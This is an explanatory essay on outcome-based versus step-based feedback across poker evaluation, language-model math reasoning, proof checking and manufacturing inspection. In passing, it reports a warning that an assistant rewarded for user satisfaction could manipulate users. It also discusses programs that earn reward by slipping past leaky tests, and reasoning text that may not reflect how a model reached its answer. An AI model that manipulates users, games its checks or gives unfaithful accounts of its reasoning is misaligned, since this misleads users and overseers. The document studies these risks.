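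On the Pluribus hands, this lowered the standard error from 99 to 75 mbb, which cuts the number of hands needed by 43.0%. The 99 comes from the same correction with equal weights, which was worse than no correction, where the standard error was 88. Compared with the unadjusted scores, the saving is about 27%. All three standard errors are far above the 25 that Brown and Sandholm achieved when they knew the program's strategy.

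Weighting can also bring back bias. If the estimate is least certain for large pots, the weighting discounts them, and a player who wins many small pots but loses a few large ones will look better than they are. The size of the bias depends on how strongly the weights are correlated with the results. Kim and Sandholm estimated it at only 3 mbb for their main model. For two other models, weighting moved Pluribus's average from −80 to about 0, and they estimated that bias accounted for the entire 80 mbb change. Under the theory behind those two models, there should have been no bias. Using them would have lowered the standard error from 83 to 74 but shifted the average by almost a full standard error.

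### Learning during a match and stopping early

Researchers now use adjusted scores for language models that play poker, where every hand costs money to run. In *PokerSkill*, Li, Wang and Huang (2026) gave models a library of expert advice and measured the effect with AIVAT. Against a strong poker program, GPT-5.5 lost 57 mbb per hand with the advice and 132 without it.

In *AV-AIVAT*, Li, Chen and Huang (2026) analyzed 71,439 hands from 15 set-ups of this kind and found that AIVAT cut the variance by a median factor of 54. They also showed that the rule about fixing the estimate in advance is stricter than necessary, because the estimate can learn from every earlier hand as long as it is fixed before the hand it will score. Earlier hands don't change the known probabilities of the cards in the next hand, so the correction for that hand still averages zero. In tests on Leduc hold'em, an estimate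 that kept learning closed more than three quarters of the gap in variance between a frozen estimate and a perfect one.

The same reasoning applies to deciding whether to correct a score at all. An evaluator who corrected a player's score only after seeing that the player had received bad cards would always raise that score.

Repeatedly checking the score and stopping when it looks good can also lead to a false conclusion. Ordinary confidence intervals assume that the number of hands was fixed in advance. In a simulated poker leaderboard comparing equally good players, stopping at the first favorable check produced a false winner 61% of the time. Even a short extension can matter. Brown and Sandholm excluded 13 hands that the professionals in the Pluribus match happened to play beyond the agreed 10,000. Including them would have raised the program's adjusted average from 47.7 to 50.9 mbb.

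Li, Chen and Huang therefore combined AIVAT with *confidence sequences*, intervals wide enough to remain valid however often the evaluator checks the results. With one version, locating a player's average to within one big blind took a median of 74 times as many hands with unadjusted scores as with adjusted ones. But this version's guarantee holds only in the long run, and matches with adjusted scores stop early. When the researchers resampled the hands, its intervals for adjusted scores wrongly excluded the true average about 12% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

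A second version uses an interval that is exact for any number of hands, but with it the unadjusted scores needed only 1.37 times as many hands as the adjusted ones. The exact interval requires a firm limit on the size of any single score, and adjusting the scores can make that limit much larger. In Leduc hold'em, for example, nobody can win or lose more than 13 chips in a hand, but the proven limit for an adjusted score is 117. The interval's width depends on this limit as well as on the variance, so lowering the variance helps much less.

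### When nobody knows the odds

The poker correction requires known odds, which are harder to obtain outside games. Risk adjustment for hospitals has a similar form. If every hospital drew its patients at random from the same population, the adjustment would average zero, and even a poor formula for predicting deaths would not favor any hospital in the long run.

But unlike cards, patients are not assigned at random, so the corrections need not average zero. An error in the formula that would only reduce precision in poker therefore biases the results for or against particular hospitals.

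## Mathematical solutions marked by final answer or by step

When a language model solves a mathematics problem, each step it writes is a decision, and the next situation is the problem plus everything written so far. Unlike in poker, where cards are dealt between decisions, no chance event follows a step, so every luck term in the skill and luck identity is zero. The model picks its words partly at random, but this randomness counts as skill in the identity.

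A solution can still be lucky in the everyday sense, because wrong steps can lead to a right answer. The identity does not measure this kind of luck, since it tracks the chance of success and not whether each step is valid. Anyone who checks only the final line will give such a solution full marks.

### How wrong steps reach right answers

In one of Uesato and colleagues' problems, a man changes his face mask twice each time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. The task is to find how many masks he uses every two days. Their model correctly worked out that he uses 6 a day. It then wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day" and that there are "2 days in a day", multiplied 6 by 2, and gave the right answer, 12. This is a mild case because the arithmetic is correct, even though the quoted statements are nonsense.

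*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives more serious examples, from a *base model*, which has learned to predict text but has had no further training, answering problems from the AIME, an American competition for high-school students. One problem concerns rhombuses whose corners lie on a certain hyperbola and whose diagonals cross at the origin. It asks for the greatest number that is always less than the square of the diagonal BD. The model wrongly assumed that every such rhombus is a square. For a square on this curve, the squared diagonal is 960, but the model also used the wrong coordinates for a point on the curve, which halved its result to 480, the correct answer to the problem.

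In another problem, each corner of an octagon is randomly colored red or blue, and the task is to find the probability that some rotation moves every blue corner to a place where a red one was. For each number of blue corners, the model counted the colorings that work.

| Blue corners | Model's count | Correct count |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 20 | 28 |
| 3 | 40 | 56 |
| 4 | 46 | 22 |
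| Total | 115 | 115 |

Three of the five counts are wrong, but the errors cancel exactly.

The model may have reproduced memorized answers to both problems and filled in working to match. The problems come from the 2024 competition, and Wen and colleagues describe only the 2025 problems as too recent to have been in the model's training data. A correct answer passes a final-answer check whether the model memorized it, guessed it or reached it by sound reasoning.

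### Similar answers but worse reasoning

In 2022, Uesato and colleagues published the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback for language models. They used GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, and a model with 70 billion parameters that is now far out of date.

For the outcome-based version, the researchers showed the model five worked examples and had it write 96 solutions to each training problem. They then trained it on the solutions that reached the right answer, and repeated this for up to five rounds. The process-based version learned by imitating complete solutions written by people. In the test, each version wrote 96 solutions per problem. The researchers took the most common final answer, or used a *scorer*, a second model trained to rate solutions, to help choose one. Human raters then read 200 solutions with right answers from each version and marked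 the first major mistake in each, if there was one.

| What the model learned from | How the researchers chose a solution | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Right final answers | Scorer trained on final answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Scorer trained on final answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
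| Human-written solutions | Scorer trained on human step labels | 14.1% | 3.5% |

With majority voting, the outcome-based and imitating versions gave wrong answers about equally often, but faulty reasoning behind right answers was nearly twice as common in the outcome-based version. The size of this gap is uncertain because the raters often disagreed. The outcome-based version's rate of such faulty reasoning was 19.8%, but it would be 7.9% if a mistake counted only when both raters saw it, and 31.7% if one rater was enough. The imitating version's rate would be 4.8% under the first rule and 18.0% under the second, so it did better under both.

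These two versions differed in more than their feedback, because one learned from a full worked solution to each problem and the other had only the final answer. The worked solutions might have improved the reasoning even if nobody had marked any steps. In a cleaner comparison, the imitating model was trained further on its own solutions that reached the right answer. This extra outcome feedback reduced wrong answers from 22.3% to 20.2%, while faulty reasoning went from 11.4% to 12.1%, a rise that could easily be chance.

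One scorer was trained only on whether final answers were correct, yet its ratings of individual steps agreed with human step labels 85% of the time and with the final-answer labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a correct step is easier for a model than working out the answer. When they trained the five-example model on this scorer's ratings instead of directly on whether its final answers were correct, faulty reasoning fell from 12.4% to 5.5%, so outcome labels could substitute fairly well for process feedback.

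Uesato and colleagues warn that this may not happen outside mathematics. A wrong step in mathematics usually spoils the answer, but an assistant rewarded for user satisfaction, for example, might get better ratings by manipulating its users, so a bad step would help the result. They recommend outcome feedback when a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and process feedback otherwise.

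Sound reasoning also made it easier to tell which answers to trust. When the scorer rejected the 30% of problems it was least confident about, the error rate on the rest fell about fivefold for the imitating model but only threefold for the outcome-based one. This may be because the scorer can score an answer more accurately when the steps leading to it are reliable.

### Picking the best of 1,860 solutions

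In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) used harder problems and many more step labels. The problems came from MATH, a collection of competition questions, and a version of GPT-4 wrote the solutions. They briefly trained this solver on its own solutions with right answers, solely to teach it to write one step per line. They compared scorers by having each one pick the best of 1,860 solutions to each problem.

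For the step scorer, people labeled each step positive, neutral or negative. A positive step was correct and made progress. A neutral one was correct and reasonable but got no closer to the answer, and everything else was negative. The labelers could see the correct final answer but not a worked solution, and they usually stopped at the first negative step. They produced about 800,000 usable labels on 75,000 solutions. The researchers mostly gave the labelers solutions that the current scorer rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, because each of these necessarily contained a mistake the scorer had missed.

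The step-by-step scorer estimates the probability that each step is correct, then multiplies these probabilities to score the whole solution. A solution with ten steps, each rated 95% likely to be correct, scores about 0.60. The other scorer was trained only on whether each solution ended in the right answer.

On 500 test problems, the step scorer picked a solution with the right answer 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the answer-trained scorer and 69.6% for majority voting. Its lead over the answer-trained scorer grew with the number of solutions to choose from. On 234 questions from recently released science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions per question, the step scorer got 72.9%, the answer-trained scorer 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%. The answer-trained scorer did worse than majority voting on the calculus, chemistry and physics questions.

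These scorers learned from different solutions, so the type of label might not explain the gap. The answer-trained scorer learned from more than ten times as many solutions, but the step-trained scorer learned from more informative ones. Lucky answers could also have misled the answer-trained scorer, because its training data marked them as correct.

To separate these explanations, Lightman and colleagues trained smaller scorers on the same solutions, using the large step scorer in place of human labelers. They trained one small scorer on step labels up to the first mistake. They trained another on a single verdict for each solution, which was "correct" only if the large scorer accepted every step. This removed most of the false positives but did not show where any mistake was. They trained a third on an ordinary final-answer check.

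| Labels for the small scorer | Lucky answers marked correct? | First mistake located? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final-answer check | Yes | No | Worst |
| One verdict based on all the steps | Mostly not | No | Better |
| Step labels | Mostly not | Yes | Best |

Removing lucky answers helped, so they explain part of the advantage of step labels. Knowing where a solution went wrong also helped, which Lightman and colleagues attribute to credit assignment. On a hard problem, most solutions contain a mistake somewhere, so a scorer learns little from being told that another one failed.

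The large scorer in this control misses some mistakes, so it is only an approximate substitute for people. The final test also checked only answers, so a scorer still got credit for picking a solution that reached the right answer by luck.

Lightman and colleagues think the two studies' results differ mainly because theirs had more step labels. In their small-scale tests, a few step labels did about as well as many answer labels, and step labels did better when both were plentiful. The 2022 study had human step labels for only 1,560 solutions, but its scorer trained on answers could learn from 96 solutions to each of about 7,000 problems. This explanation is plausible for scorers, but Lightman and colleagues did not test whether a solver learns better reasoning from step labels, which was closer to the 2022 study's question.

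### When a guess is likely to be right

Lucky answers should be common when there are few possible answers, or when sound reasoning is rare. Suppose that sound reasoning always gives the right answer and unsound reasoning picks one of *k* possible answers at random. If a fraction *p* of attempts reason soundly, the share of right answers that are lucky is

((1 − p)/k) / (p + (1 − p)/k).

| Possible answers | Lucky share if 60% of attempts are sound | If 10% are sound | If 1% are sound |
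|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 82% | 98% |
| 4 | 14% | 69% | 96% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.9% | 9% |

The top and bottom rows resemble a comparison by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*. They tested several models on 500 problems from MATH and found that the answer and the reasoning were almost always both right or both wrong. They also had models read two responses to a request, criticize them and choose the better one. In one example, the model correctly preferred the first of two answers about the French Revolution, but it did so because that answer was better structured, and it called both factually correct. The human reviewer preferred the first answer because the second contained historical errors.

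Of the choices that matched the human preference, 26.10% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's rested on flawed criticism, as did 33.62% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44.24% of those made by a small model trained to judge responses. Guessing would explain much of this. A guess between two responses is right half the time, so there should be about as many lucky choices as wrong ones. Gemini chose correctly 82% of the time, which suggests that about 18 of every 82 correct choices, or 22%, were lucky. The same calculation gives 24% for Claude and 54% for the small model. These rough estimates rank the models in the same order as the measured rates.

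The measured rates are also rough. Wang and colleagues counted a model's criticism as sound if its main points resembled those of a human reviewer, so a criticism that gave a different but equally good reason would count as flawed. This method matched their own judgment on 45 of 49 examples.

The number of possible answers can't explain every case. The grade-school problems of 2022 also had whole-number answers that were hard to guess, yet up to a fifth of right answers came with a wrong step. Some mistakes, like the one about the face masks, don't affect the arithmetic. Stronger models probably also make fewer mistakes of either kind, which would help explain why lucky answers on MATH were a problem for Lightman and colleagues but almost absent in 2026.

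According to Wang and colleagues, developers usually remove multiple-choice questions from mathematical training data or rewrite them so that the model must supply its own answer. Neither is possible when the task is to choose between two responses, so Wang and colleagues added a reward for criticism that resembled a human reviewer's, but only when the choice was also right. This improved a small model's accuracy on all seven test sets, by 0.4 to 3.2 percentage points.

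A similar approach worked for questions about recordings, which often have four options. *AudioRSI* (Fan, Ren and colleagues, 2026) kept the reward for a right answer but added one based on the model's own comparisons of its reasoning. Accuracy on one test was 76.1%, compared with 74.6% for a system trained on the same data without this addition. The difference is small, but it suggests that separating sound reasoning from lucky guesses can also improve the answers.

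Guessing a correct computer program is almost impossible because programs can take so many forms, but a wrong program can still pass if the tests happen to miss its fault. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) describes an audit of 2,821 programs that had earned a reward in training but looked like false passes. About 48% were definitely wrong, with a 95% interval from 36% to 61%. The others included acceptable programs that a defective extra test had rejected.

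*Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) notes that automatic checkers make systematic rather than random errors, and that the pattern of false passes can determine whether training levels off or collapses. For example, a checker that always accepts the same wrong method adds bias as well as noise.

### The argument that sound reasoning wins on average

Rewarding final answers is now the main way to train models in mathematics. The best argument for it is that sound reasoning reaches the correct answer more often than unsound reasoning, so it receives more credit in the long run even if some lucky answers are also rewarded. Wen and colleagues formalized this argument as a theorem.

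Let α be the chance that an attempt with sound reasoning gives the right answer, and β the chance for unsound reasoning. Their key assumption, which they call "logical coherence", is that α is greater than β. If a fraction *p* of attempts are sound, the average result is pα + (1 − p)β. GRPO gives each attempt its own result minus this average, so the expected credit is

(1 − p)(α − β) for sound reasoning, and −p(α − β) for unsound reasoning.

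The version of GRPO in the theorem also divides both by the standard deviation of the results, without changing their signs. It reinforces sound reasoning and discourages unsound reasoning whenever α exceeds β, even if sound attempts are rare.

For example, suppose that 30% of attempts are sound, and that sound attempts succeed 90% of the time and unsound ones 20% of the time. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, the average result is 0.41. When each attempt is rewarded by its result minus this average, every correct answer receives +0.59, including the roughly one third that were reached by luck. Sound reasoning still averages +0.49 and unsound reasoning −0.21, so in this model the lucky answers only add noise.

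The theorem treats all unsound reasoning as one group, but individual bad habits can succeed more often than the average. If a faulty shortcut gives the right answer 60% of the time, it earns +0.19 at first, and training discourages it only once the model's average success rate exceeds 60%. If the shortcut always works on the training problems, training never discourages it. When every attempt at a problem succeeds, each one scores exactly the average, and the feedback stops. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that α may not exceed β for some problems, and that training could then reinforce wrong reasoning.

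They also tested the argument with real models. A common measure, Pass@K, is the chance that at least one of K attempts gives the right answer. Yue and others had found that base models catch up with reward-trained models on this measure when K is large. This suggested that training only makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already produce. Wen and colleagues replied that many of the base model's successes are lucky. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so someone guessing at random would have a 64% chance of solving a given problem at least once in 1,024 attempts (1 − 0.999¹⁰²⁴).

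Their alternative, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only if both the reasoning ("chain of thought") and the answer are correct. There were too many solutions to check by hand, so they had an 8-billion-parameter model judge each one three times and checked some of its verdicts on hard problems themselves. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems, the base model caught up with the trained model on Pass@K but stayed behind on CoT-Pass@K, even with 1,024 attempts. The difference was less clear on two easier sets of problems, and training brought no improvement on a set that included many physics questions.

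This is good evidence that rewarding final answers can improve reasoning, but the evidence depends on the judge. The judge is told to count missing steps as a fault, so a base model that writes brief but correct solutions may look worse than it is. Asking the judge three times removes only errors that vary between attempts.

Wen and colleagues' training run supports the argument but also shows its limits. The share of right answers with sound reasoning rose steadily from the start. But after 180 training steps, the model was getting nearly all the easier problems right, and the judge still found faults in a substantial share of the solutions. The calculation predicts this, because a problem the model always gets right provides no further feedback.

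*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) raises two further concerns. Reasoning is verifiable in this sense if someone else can follow it to the same answer. The paper tests this by having a second model predict the answer from the question and the written steps. Reasoning is causally important if the answer depends on it. Uesato and colleagues had already cautioned that the written steps may not reflect the calculation inside the model. Every line could then be correct without having helped produce the answer, and neither marking the final answer nor marking the steps would reveal this.

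### When the solver corrects its own mistake

A solver who reaches the right answer after a wrong step may have noticed the mistake and fixed it, rather than been lucky. Catching mistakes is a useful skill, but a step scorer that multiplies together each step's probability of being correct would still mark the whole solution down for the wrong step. In such cases the final answer can be the better guide.

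*Can Large Reasoning Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?* (2025) describes an attempt to teach this skill. The researchers planted a mistake in a solution, then had a model continue from there and told it to correct any errors it noticed. The model earned +1 for a right final answer and −1 otherwise. The researchers had also tried having another model give partial marks for the early steps, but dropped this because the final-answer reward worked better. The result shows that process feedback has to be good enough to justify replacing a reliable check of the answer, though one judge in one experiment does not show that partial marks always do worse.

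### Proofs that a computer checks

All of a proof's value lies in its steps, because the question already states the conclusion and there is no final number to compare with an answer key. Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, can check these steps automatically. The author writes the theorem and the proof as code, and a small program at Lean's core checks that each inference follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results. If any inference fails, Lean rejects the proof.

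The model that treated every rhombus as a square could not have passed this check, because it would have had to prove that the rhombuses in the problem are squares, and no such proof exists. Its second mistake could not have made up for the first. In Wen and colleagues' notation, β is zero, so the assumption that α exceeds β holds whenever sound reasoning has any chance of success. The check still gives the whole proof a single pass or fail, but a pass now guarantees that every step is valid.

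A model can still find a proof by luck, for instance by trying thousands of random steps until one works. But the proof is as valid as one a mathematician planned in advance.

However, Lean checks a proof only against the theorem as written in code. If that theorem is easier than the intended one, a valid proof of it does not settle the original question. People therefore still have to check that the formal statement matches the intended theorem. They also have to check that the proof adds no unwanted axioms and contains no unfinished parts, which Lean lets authors mark with a placeholder.

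A solver also learns little from a pass or fail about how close a failed attempt came. An otherwise correct proof can fail because of one invalid line, and some valid lines may contribute nothing to the argument. But Lean also reports where a check failed, so a solver can get some feedback on individual steps without a human marker.

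## Finding a faulty step from final results alone

Lean can report where a proof went wrong, but many processes give only a final result. Computer chips, for example, are made from silicon wafers that go through dozens of manufacturing stages. If a wafer fails its final test, the result doesn't show which stage damaged it. To find the stage, engineers can compare the final results of many wafers, so the practical question is how many they need.

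In some theorems, the number of final results needed to find a faulty step grows *polynomially* with the length of the process, for example as its square or cube. In others it grows *exponentially*, so each extra step multiplies it by some factor. The theorems seem to conflict, but they rest on different assumptions about what the learner can see, how the steps combine into a result, and which situations the data include.

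### How later stages blur an early fault

Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, uses the example of a wafer line with 50 stages and only a pass-or-fail test at the end. After each stage a wafer has a grade, such as within specification, marginal or defective, and later stages can change it. Polishing may repair a marginal wafer, for instance, but it occasionally damages a good one. Emadi gives these illustrative chances for a single stage:

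| Grade before the stage | Within specification afterwards | Marginal afterwards | Defective afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within specification | 85% | 14% | 1% |
| Marginal | 55% | 35% | 10% |
| Defective | 20% | 30% | 50% |

A wafer that arrives within specification and one that arrives defective can leave with the same grade. Adding the smaller figure from each column gives the overlap between the top and bottom rows, which is 20% + 14% + 1% = 35%. The larger this overlap, the less we can tell about a wafer's old grade from its new one.

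Emadi uses the *chi-squared divergence* to measure how much of the difference remains. For two sets of probabilities p and q, it is the sum of (p − q)²/q over all the grades. It is zero when the two sets are identical, and the number of wafers needed to tell them apart is roughly inversely proportional to it. Each stage multiplies the divergence by at most η (eta), a number between 0 and 1. If η is 0, the new grade doesn't depend on the old one, and if η is 1, the stage can preserve the whole difference. For the stage in the table, the overlap of 35% means η is at most 0.65.

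Suppose wafers on a line are either good or bad, and each stage after the first switches a wafer from one to the other 3.9% of the time. Then η = (1 − 2 × 0.039)² = 0.85. Wafers that were good after the first stage pass the final test more often than wafers that were bad, but the gap shrinks as more stages follow. It is 92 percentage points if one stage follows, 44 if ten follow, 13 if 25 follow and 1.9 if 49 follow. The number of wafers needed to detect the gap grows with the square of the factor by which it shrinks, as it did for hospital death rates.

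### The critical horizon

Emadi's main theorem concerns an engineer who suspects one particular stage and wants to know whether it works properly. The number of final results, n, must satisfy

n ≥ (1 − ε)² / (η^(H−t) Δ²).

H is the number of stages and t is the position of the suspected one, so H − t stages follow it. Δ² is the chi-squared divergence between the grades a working stage produces and the grades a faulty one produces, measured just after the suspected stage. With two grades, Δ² is about 0.2 if a working stage produces 72% good wafers and a faulty one 50%. ε is the total error the engineer will accept, meaning the chance of blaming a working stage plus the chance of clearing a faulty one.

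The bound combines two facts. First, after H − t blurring stages, the divergence between the final results is at most η^(H−t)Δ². Second, a general limit on statistical tests requires n times the remaining divergence to be at least (1 − ε)². With Δ² = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, the minimum number of wafers is roughly as follows.

| Stages after the suspected one | η = 0.90 | η = 0.85 | η = 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
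| 10 | 12 | 21 | 300 |
| 25 | 56 | 240 | 190,000 |
| 40 | 270 | 2,700 | 120 million |
| 49 | 710 | 11,600 | 6 billion |

An engineer with a fixed number of wafers can turn the formula around to find how far back the final test can reach. Rearranging it gives

η^(H−t) ≥ (1 − ε)² / (nΔ²),

and taking logarithms gives

H − t ≤ ln(nΔ² / (1 − ε)²) / ln(1/η).

Emadi calls the right-hand side the *critical horizon*. With 10,000 wafers and Δ² = 0.2, nΔ² is 2,000, and its natural logarithm is 7.6. Ignoring the small correction for ε, the horizon is about 47 stages (7.6/0.163) at η = 0.85 and about 72 stages (7.6/0.105) at η = 0.90. Extra wafers help little because n appears inside a logarithm. At η = 0.85, doubling the number of wafers adds only about four stages.

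Emadi concludes that the 50-stage line needs an intermediate check at η = 0.85 but not at η = 0.90. The result at η = 0.85 is close. With ε = 0.1, the horizon is 48 stages, so only the first stage, which has 49 after it, is beyond the horizon, and 11,600 wafers instead of 10,000 would satisfy the bound. The value of η matters much more, since the horizon would be at most 18 stages if every stage resembled the three-grade table. Emadi's values are illustrative. For a real line, Emadi suggests using production data to estimate how often each stage moves items from one grade to another, then calculating the overlap as above to get an upper limit on η.

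The bound is also only a minimum, so a stage inside the horizon may still be too hard to assess. In the two-grade line at η = 0.85, a first-stage fault with Δ² = 0.2 changes the final pass rate by 0.4 percentage points. The engineer would need about 156,000 wafers, 13 times the minimum, to keep each kind of error to 5%. At that standard, 10,000 wafers let the engineer look back 32 stages instead of 48. At η = 0.90, the same number lets the engineer look back 49 stages, just enough to cover the whole line.

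Emadi checked the formula on simulated processes with ten possible states. With η = 0.7 and 1,000 final results for each hypothesis, a simple test gave the right answer 89% of the time one stage from the end. Its accuracy fell to chance about 23 stages from the end, near the predicted horizon of 26. Emadi built these processes to fit the theorem's assumptions, so the simulations support the mathematics but don't show that real production lines behave this way.

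Another limitation is that the engineer already suspects a particular stage. The pass rate alone would not show which stage is at fault, because a mild fault near the end of the line can lower it as much as a severe fault near the start. To find the faulty stage, engineers would have to vary one stage at a time, for example by sending half the wafers through a different machine at that stage.

### Where to put checkpoints

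A *checkpoint* is an inspection partway along the line. With checkpoints, the trace of a fault only has to survive until the next inspection rather than the final test. Emadi proves that spacing the checkpoints evenly is best if every stage blurs the grades equally, because the hardest stage to assess is then the one furthest from the next checkpoint.

In Emadi's example, a final test costs $10 per wafer and an intermediate inspection costs $50. The table applies the bound with η = 0.85, Δ² = 0.2 and ε = 0.1.

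| Checkpoints | Position | Longest wait for an inspection | Minimum wafers | Minimum cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49 stages | 11,600 | $116,000 |
| One | After stage 25 | 24 stages | 200 | $12,000 |
| Two | After stages 17 and 34 | 16 stages | 55 | $6,000 |

Adding one checkpoint makes each wafer six times as expensive to test, but the study needs about a sixtieth as many wafers. In Emadi's example, the engineers inspect all 10,000 wafers at the midpoint, which would add $500,000. The bound suggests that inspecting a small fraction of them might be enough. Repeating the later stages many times from the same starting point helps less, because such repeats tend to fail together.

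Emadi also simulated a 20-stage process with three checkpoints. The worst error for any stage was 0.41 with checkpoints after stages 5, 10 and 15. It was 0.69 for a random arrangement and 0.77 when the checkpoints were bunched near either end.

Even spacing is no longer best when some stages blur more than others. Emadi then gives each stage a length of ln(1/η), so that a stage with heavier blurring counts as longer. The designer starts at the beginning, goes as far as the number of items allows, places a checkpoint there, and repeats the process from that checkpoint. This rule uses the fewest checkpoints possible.

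One example is a customer's journey through 50 contacts with a company, where η = 0.6 for the first 11 contacts and η = 0.95 for the rest. With 1,000 customers, Δ² = 0.3 and ε = 0.1, the total length between checks can be at most 5.9. The first 11 contacts have a length of 5.6, so the rule places the only checkpoint after contact 16. A checkpoint at the midpoint would come too late, because the first 25 contacts have a length of 6.3.

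For the sample size to grow only polynomially with the length of the process, H, the number of checkpoints has to grow at least in proportion to H/ln H, which is nearly as fast as H itself. Even then, the designer can't just add up the checkpoint scores, because one failed stage can ruin a wafer that did well at all the others.

### When totals are enough

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) reached a much more favorable conclusion about final results. In the paper, the learner has a record of every situation and every step. Each step earns a reward, but the learner sees only the total. In the wafer line, each stage would add some value to the wafer, depending on the wafer's grade and the machine's setting, and the records would show the grades, the settings and only the total value.

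Their theorem has four main conditions:

- The final result is the sum of the rewards for the steps.
- Each situation summarizes the past, so what happens next depends only on the current situation and step and not on how the wafer got there.
- The learner has a list of candidate reward models, and one of them is correct.
- The records cover the situations and steps that a new policy would meet.

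They measure coverage with a coefficient, C. For each combination of situation and choice, they divide its probability under the new policy by its probability in the records, and C is the largest of these ratios. Suppose past operators chose a high or low setting at random at every stage, the settings don't affect the grades, and the engineers want to evaluate a policy of always choosing low. Every combination of a grade and a low setting is twice as common under the new policy as in the records, so C is 2. Covering whole sequences is much harder. Only about one wafer in a thousand trillion (2⁵⁰) would have received 50 low settings in a row.

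The learner tries each candidate reward model, adds up the rewards it assigns to the steps of each record, and keeps the model whose sums come closest to the recorded totals. It can then fill in the missing step rewards and use any method designed for process feedback. Jia and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, this holds for every policy π:

|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≤ constant × H^(3/2) × √(C ln(M/δ) / n).

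J(π) is the policy's true expected total, on a scale from 0 to 1, and Ĵ(π) is its expected total under the fitted rewards. H is again the number of steps, M is the number of candidate models and n is the number of records.

The number of records needed grows only as a power of H. If C stays the same, the learner needs 1,000 times as many records to guarantee the same error for a process ten times as long. That may be impractical, but exponential growth would be far worse.

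Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, calculated more precisely how many records a learner needs when it sees only totals. Each of the H steps earns between 0 and 1, so totals run up to H. With good coverage, the learner needs on the order of H⁴/γ² records to come within γ of the best policy's expected total, and no method can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. For learners who see every step's reward, the known minimum is on the order of H³/γ². Learning from totals therefore takes about H times as many records, or 50 times as many for a 50-step process, if the constants are similar.

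Jia and colleagues suggest that any advantage of process feedback in practice probably comes from weaknesses in the learning algorithms rather than from a lack of information in the results. Their theorem supports this only where its conditions hold and the learner can collect the extra records. If learning from results takes 50 times as many records, a learner with a fixed budget could easily do better with process feedback.

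### Why the errors cannot keep cancelling

Totals can reveal the separate rewards when a model's errors at different steps don't cancel for every wafer. Suppose the fitted model overestimates the reward for the low setting by 0.1 at stage 1 and underestimates it by 0.1 at stage 2. Its totals are right for wafers that received both low settings or neither. But if operators chose the settings independently, half the wafers received exactly one low setting, and the model's total is wrong by 0.1 for each of those.

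Some errors cancel every time. The model might credit all wafers with 0.1 too much at stage 1 and 0.1 too little at stage 2, whatever the settings. No total would reveal this error, but it would be harmless because it wouldn't change which setting looks better.

The proof extends this reasoning to long sequences. When many records pass through the same situation, the steps before it are unrelated to the steps after it, because the situation summarizes the past. If the model's accumulated error before that point varied from record to record, later errors could not reliably cancel it, and many of the model's totals would be visibly wrong. So if a model fits the totals well, its accumulated errors before and after most of the common situations must be nearly constant across records.

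There may be exceptions, but they must be rare in the records. The new policy encounters each one at most C times as often, so if C is small, they are rare under that policy too. Applying this argument at each step in turn introduces a factor that is a power of H, whereas comparing whole sequences could introduce one that grows exponentially.

### When a situation contains the whole text so far

A language model's situation usually includes everything written so far, so two records can share a late situation only if their text is identical up to that point. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that coverage of situations then amounts to coverage of whole sequences, because the last situation contains the entire sequence. If a new policy always picks a particular one of two equally likely continuations at each of 50 steps, C is 2⁵⁰ instead of 2.

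The proof also relies on comparing records that reach the same situation by different routes, and that comparison is no longer possible. The theorem still holds for language models, but its bound on the error becomes too large to guarantee anything. Learning from final answers may still work, because the actual error can be far below the bound.

A learner might do much better by treating texts with the same meaning as one situation. Emadi gives the example of "Therefore x = 5" and "Thus we conclude x equals 5", which make the same claim. If the rest of the solution depends only on the meaning, grouping texts this way greatly improves coverage. Nobody has to mark any steps, but the learner has to discover which differences in wording don't matter.

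Some experimental evidence suggests that models can learn about steps from final verdicts. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), models learned to judge other models' work with a reward only for the final judgement, and they also became better at locating the first faulty step. On tasks where an AI agent carries out a series of actions, the accuracy of three small models rose by an average of 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points.

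These gains were smaller and less consistent than those in mathematics. To judge a mathematical answer, a model usually has to check each line of the derivation. But an agent may fail because it left out a necessary action or collected too little evidence, so there may be no clearly wrong step.

### An exponential gap with only two steps

Jia and colleagues' learner works from existing records, whereas the learner in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) chooses what to try and sees only the total reward after each attempt. The paper measures the difficulty of the problem with a coefficient that is small when a single set of records could cover all the policies under consideration well. If the coefficient is small and the learner's candidate models are suitable, the number of attempts needed grows only polynomially with the number of steps, H. This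 is about H times as many attempts as a comparable method needs when it sees every reward.

However, the learner has to explore carefully. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the first step earns 0.20 whatever the learner does, and the second earns 0.20 for action A and 0.19 for action B. A rival model assigns 0 to the first step, 0.38 to A and 0.39 to B. Both models correctly predict a total of 0.39 after B, so a learner that has only tried B can't tell them apart. If it adopts the rival model, it predicts a total of 0.38 from A and never tries it, although A would give 0.40. More attempts with B won't correct the mistake. Chen and colleagues' method avoids this by fitting rewards and values together and favoring explanations of the data that predict a high total.

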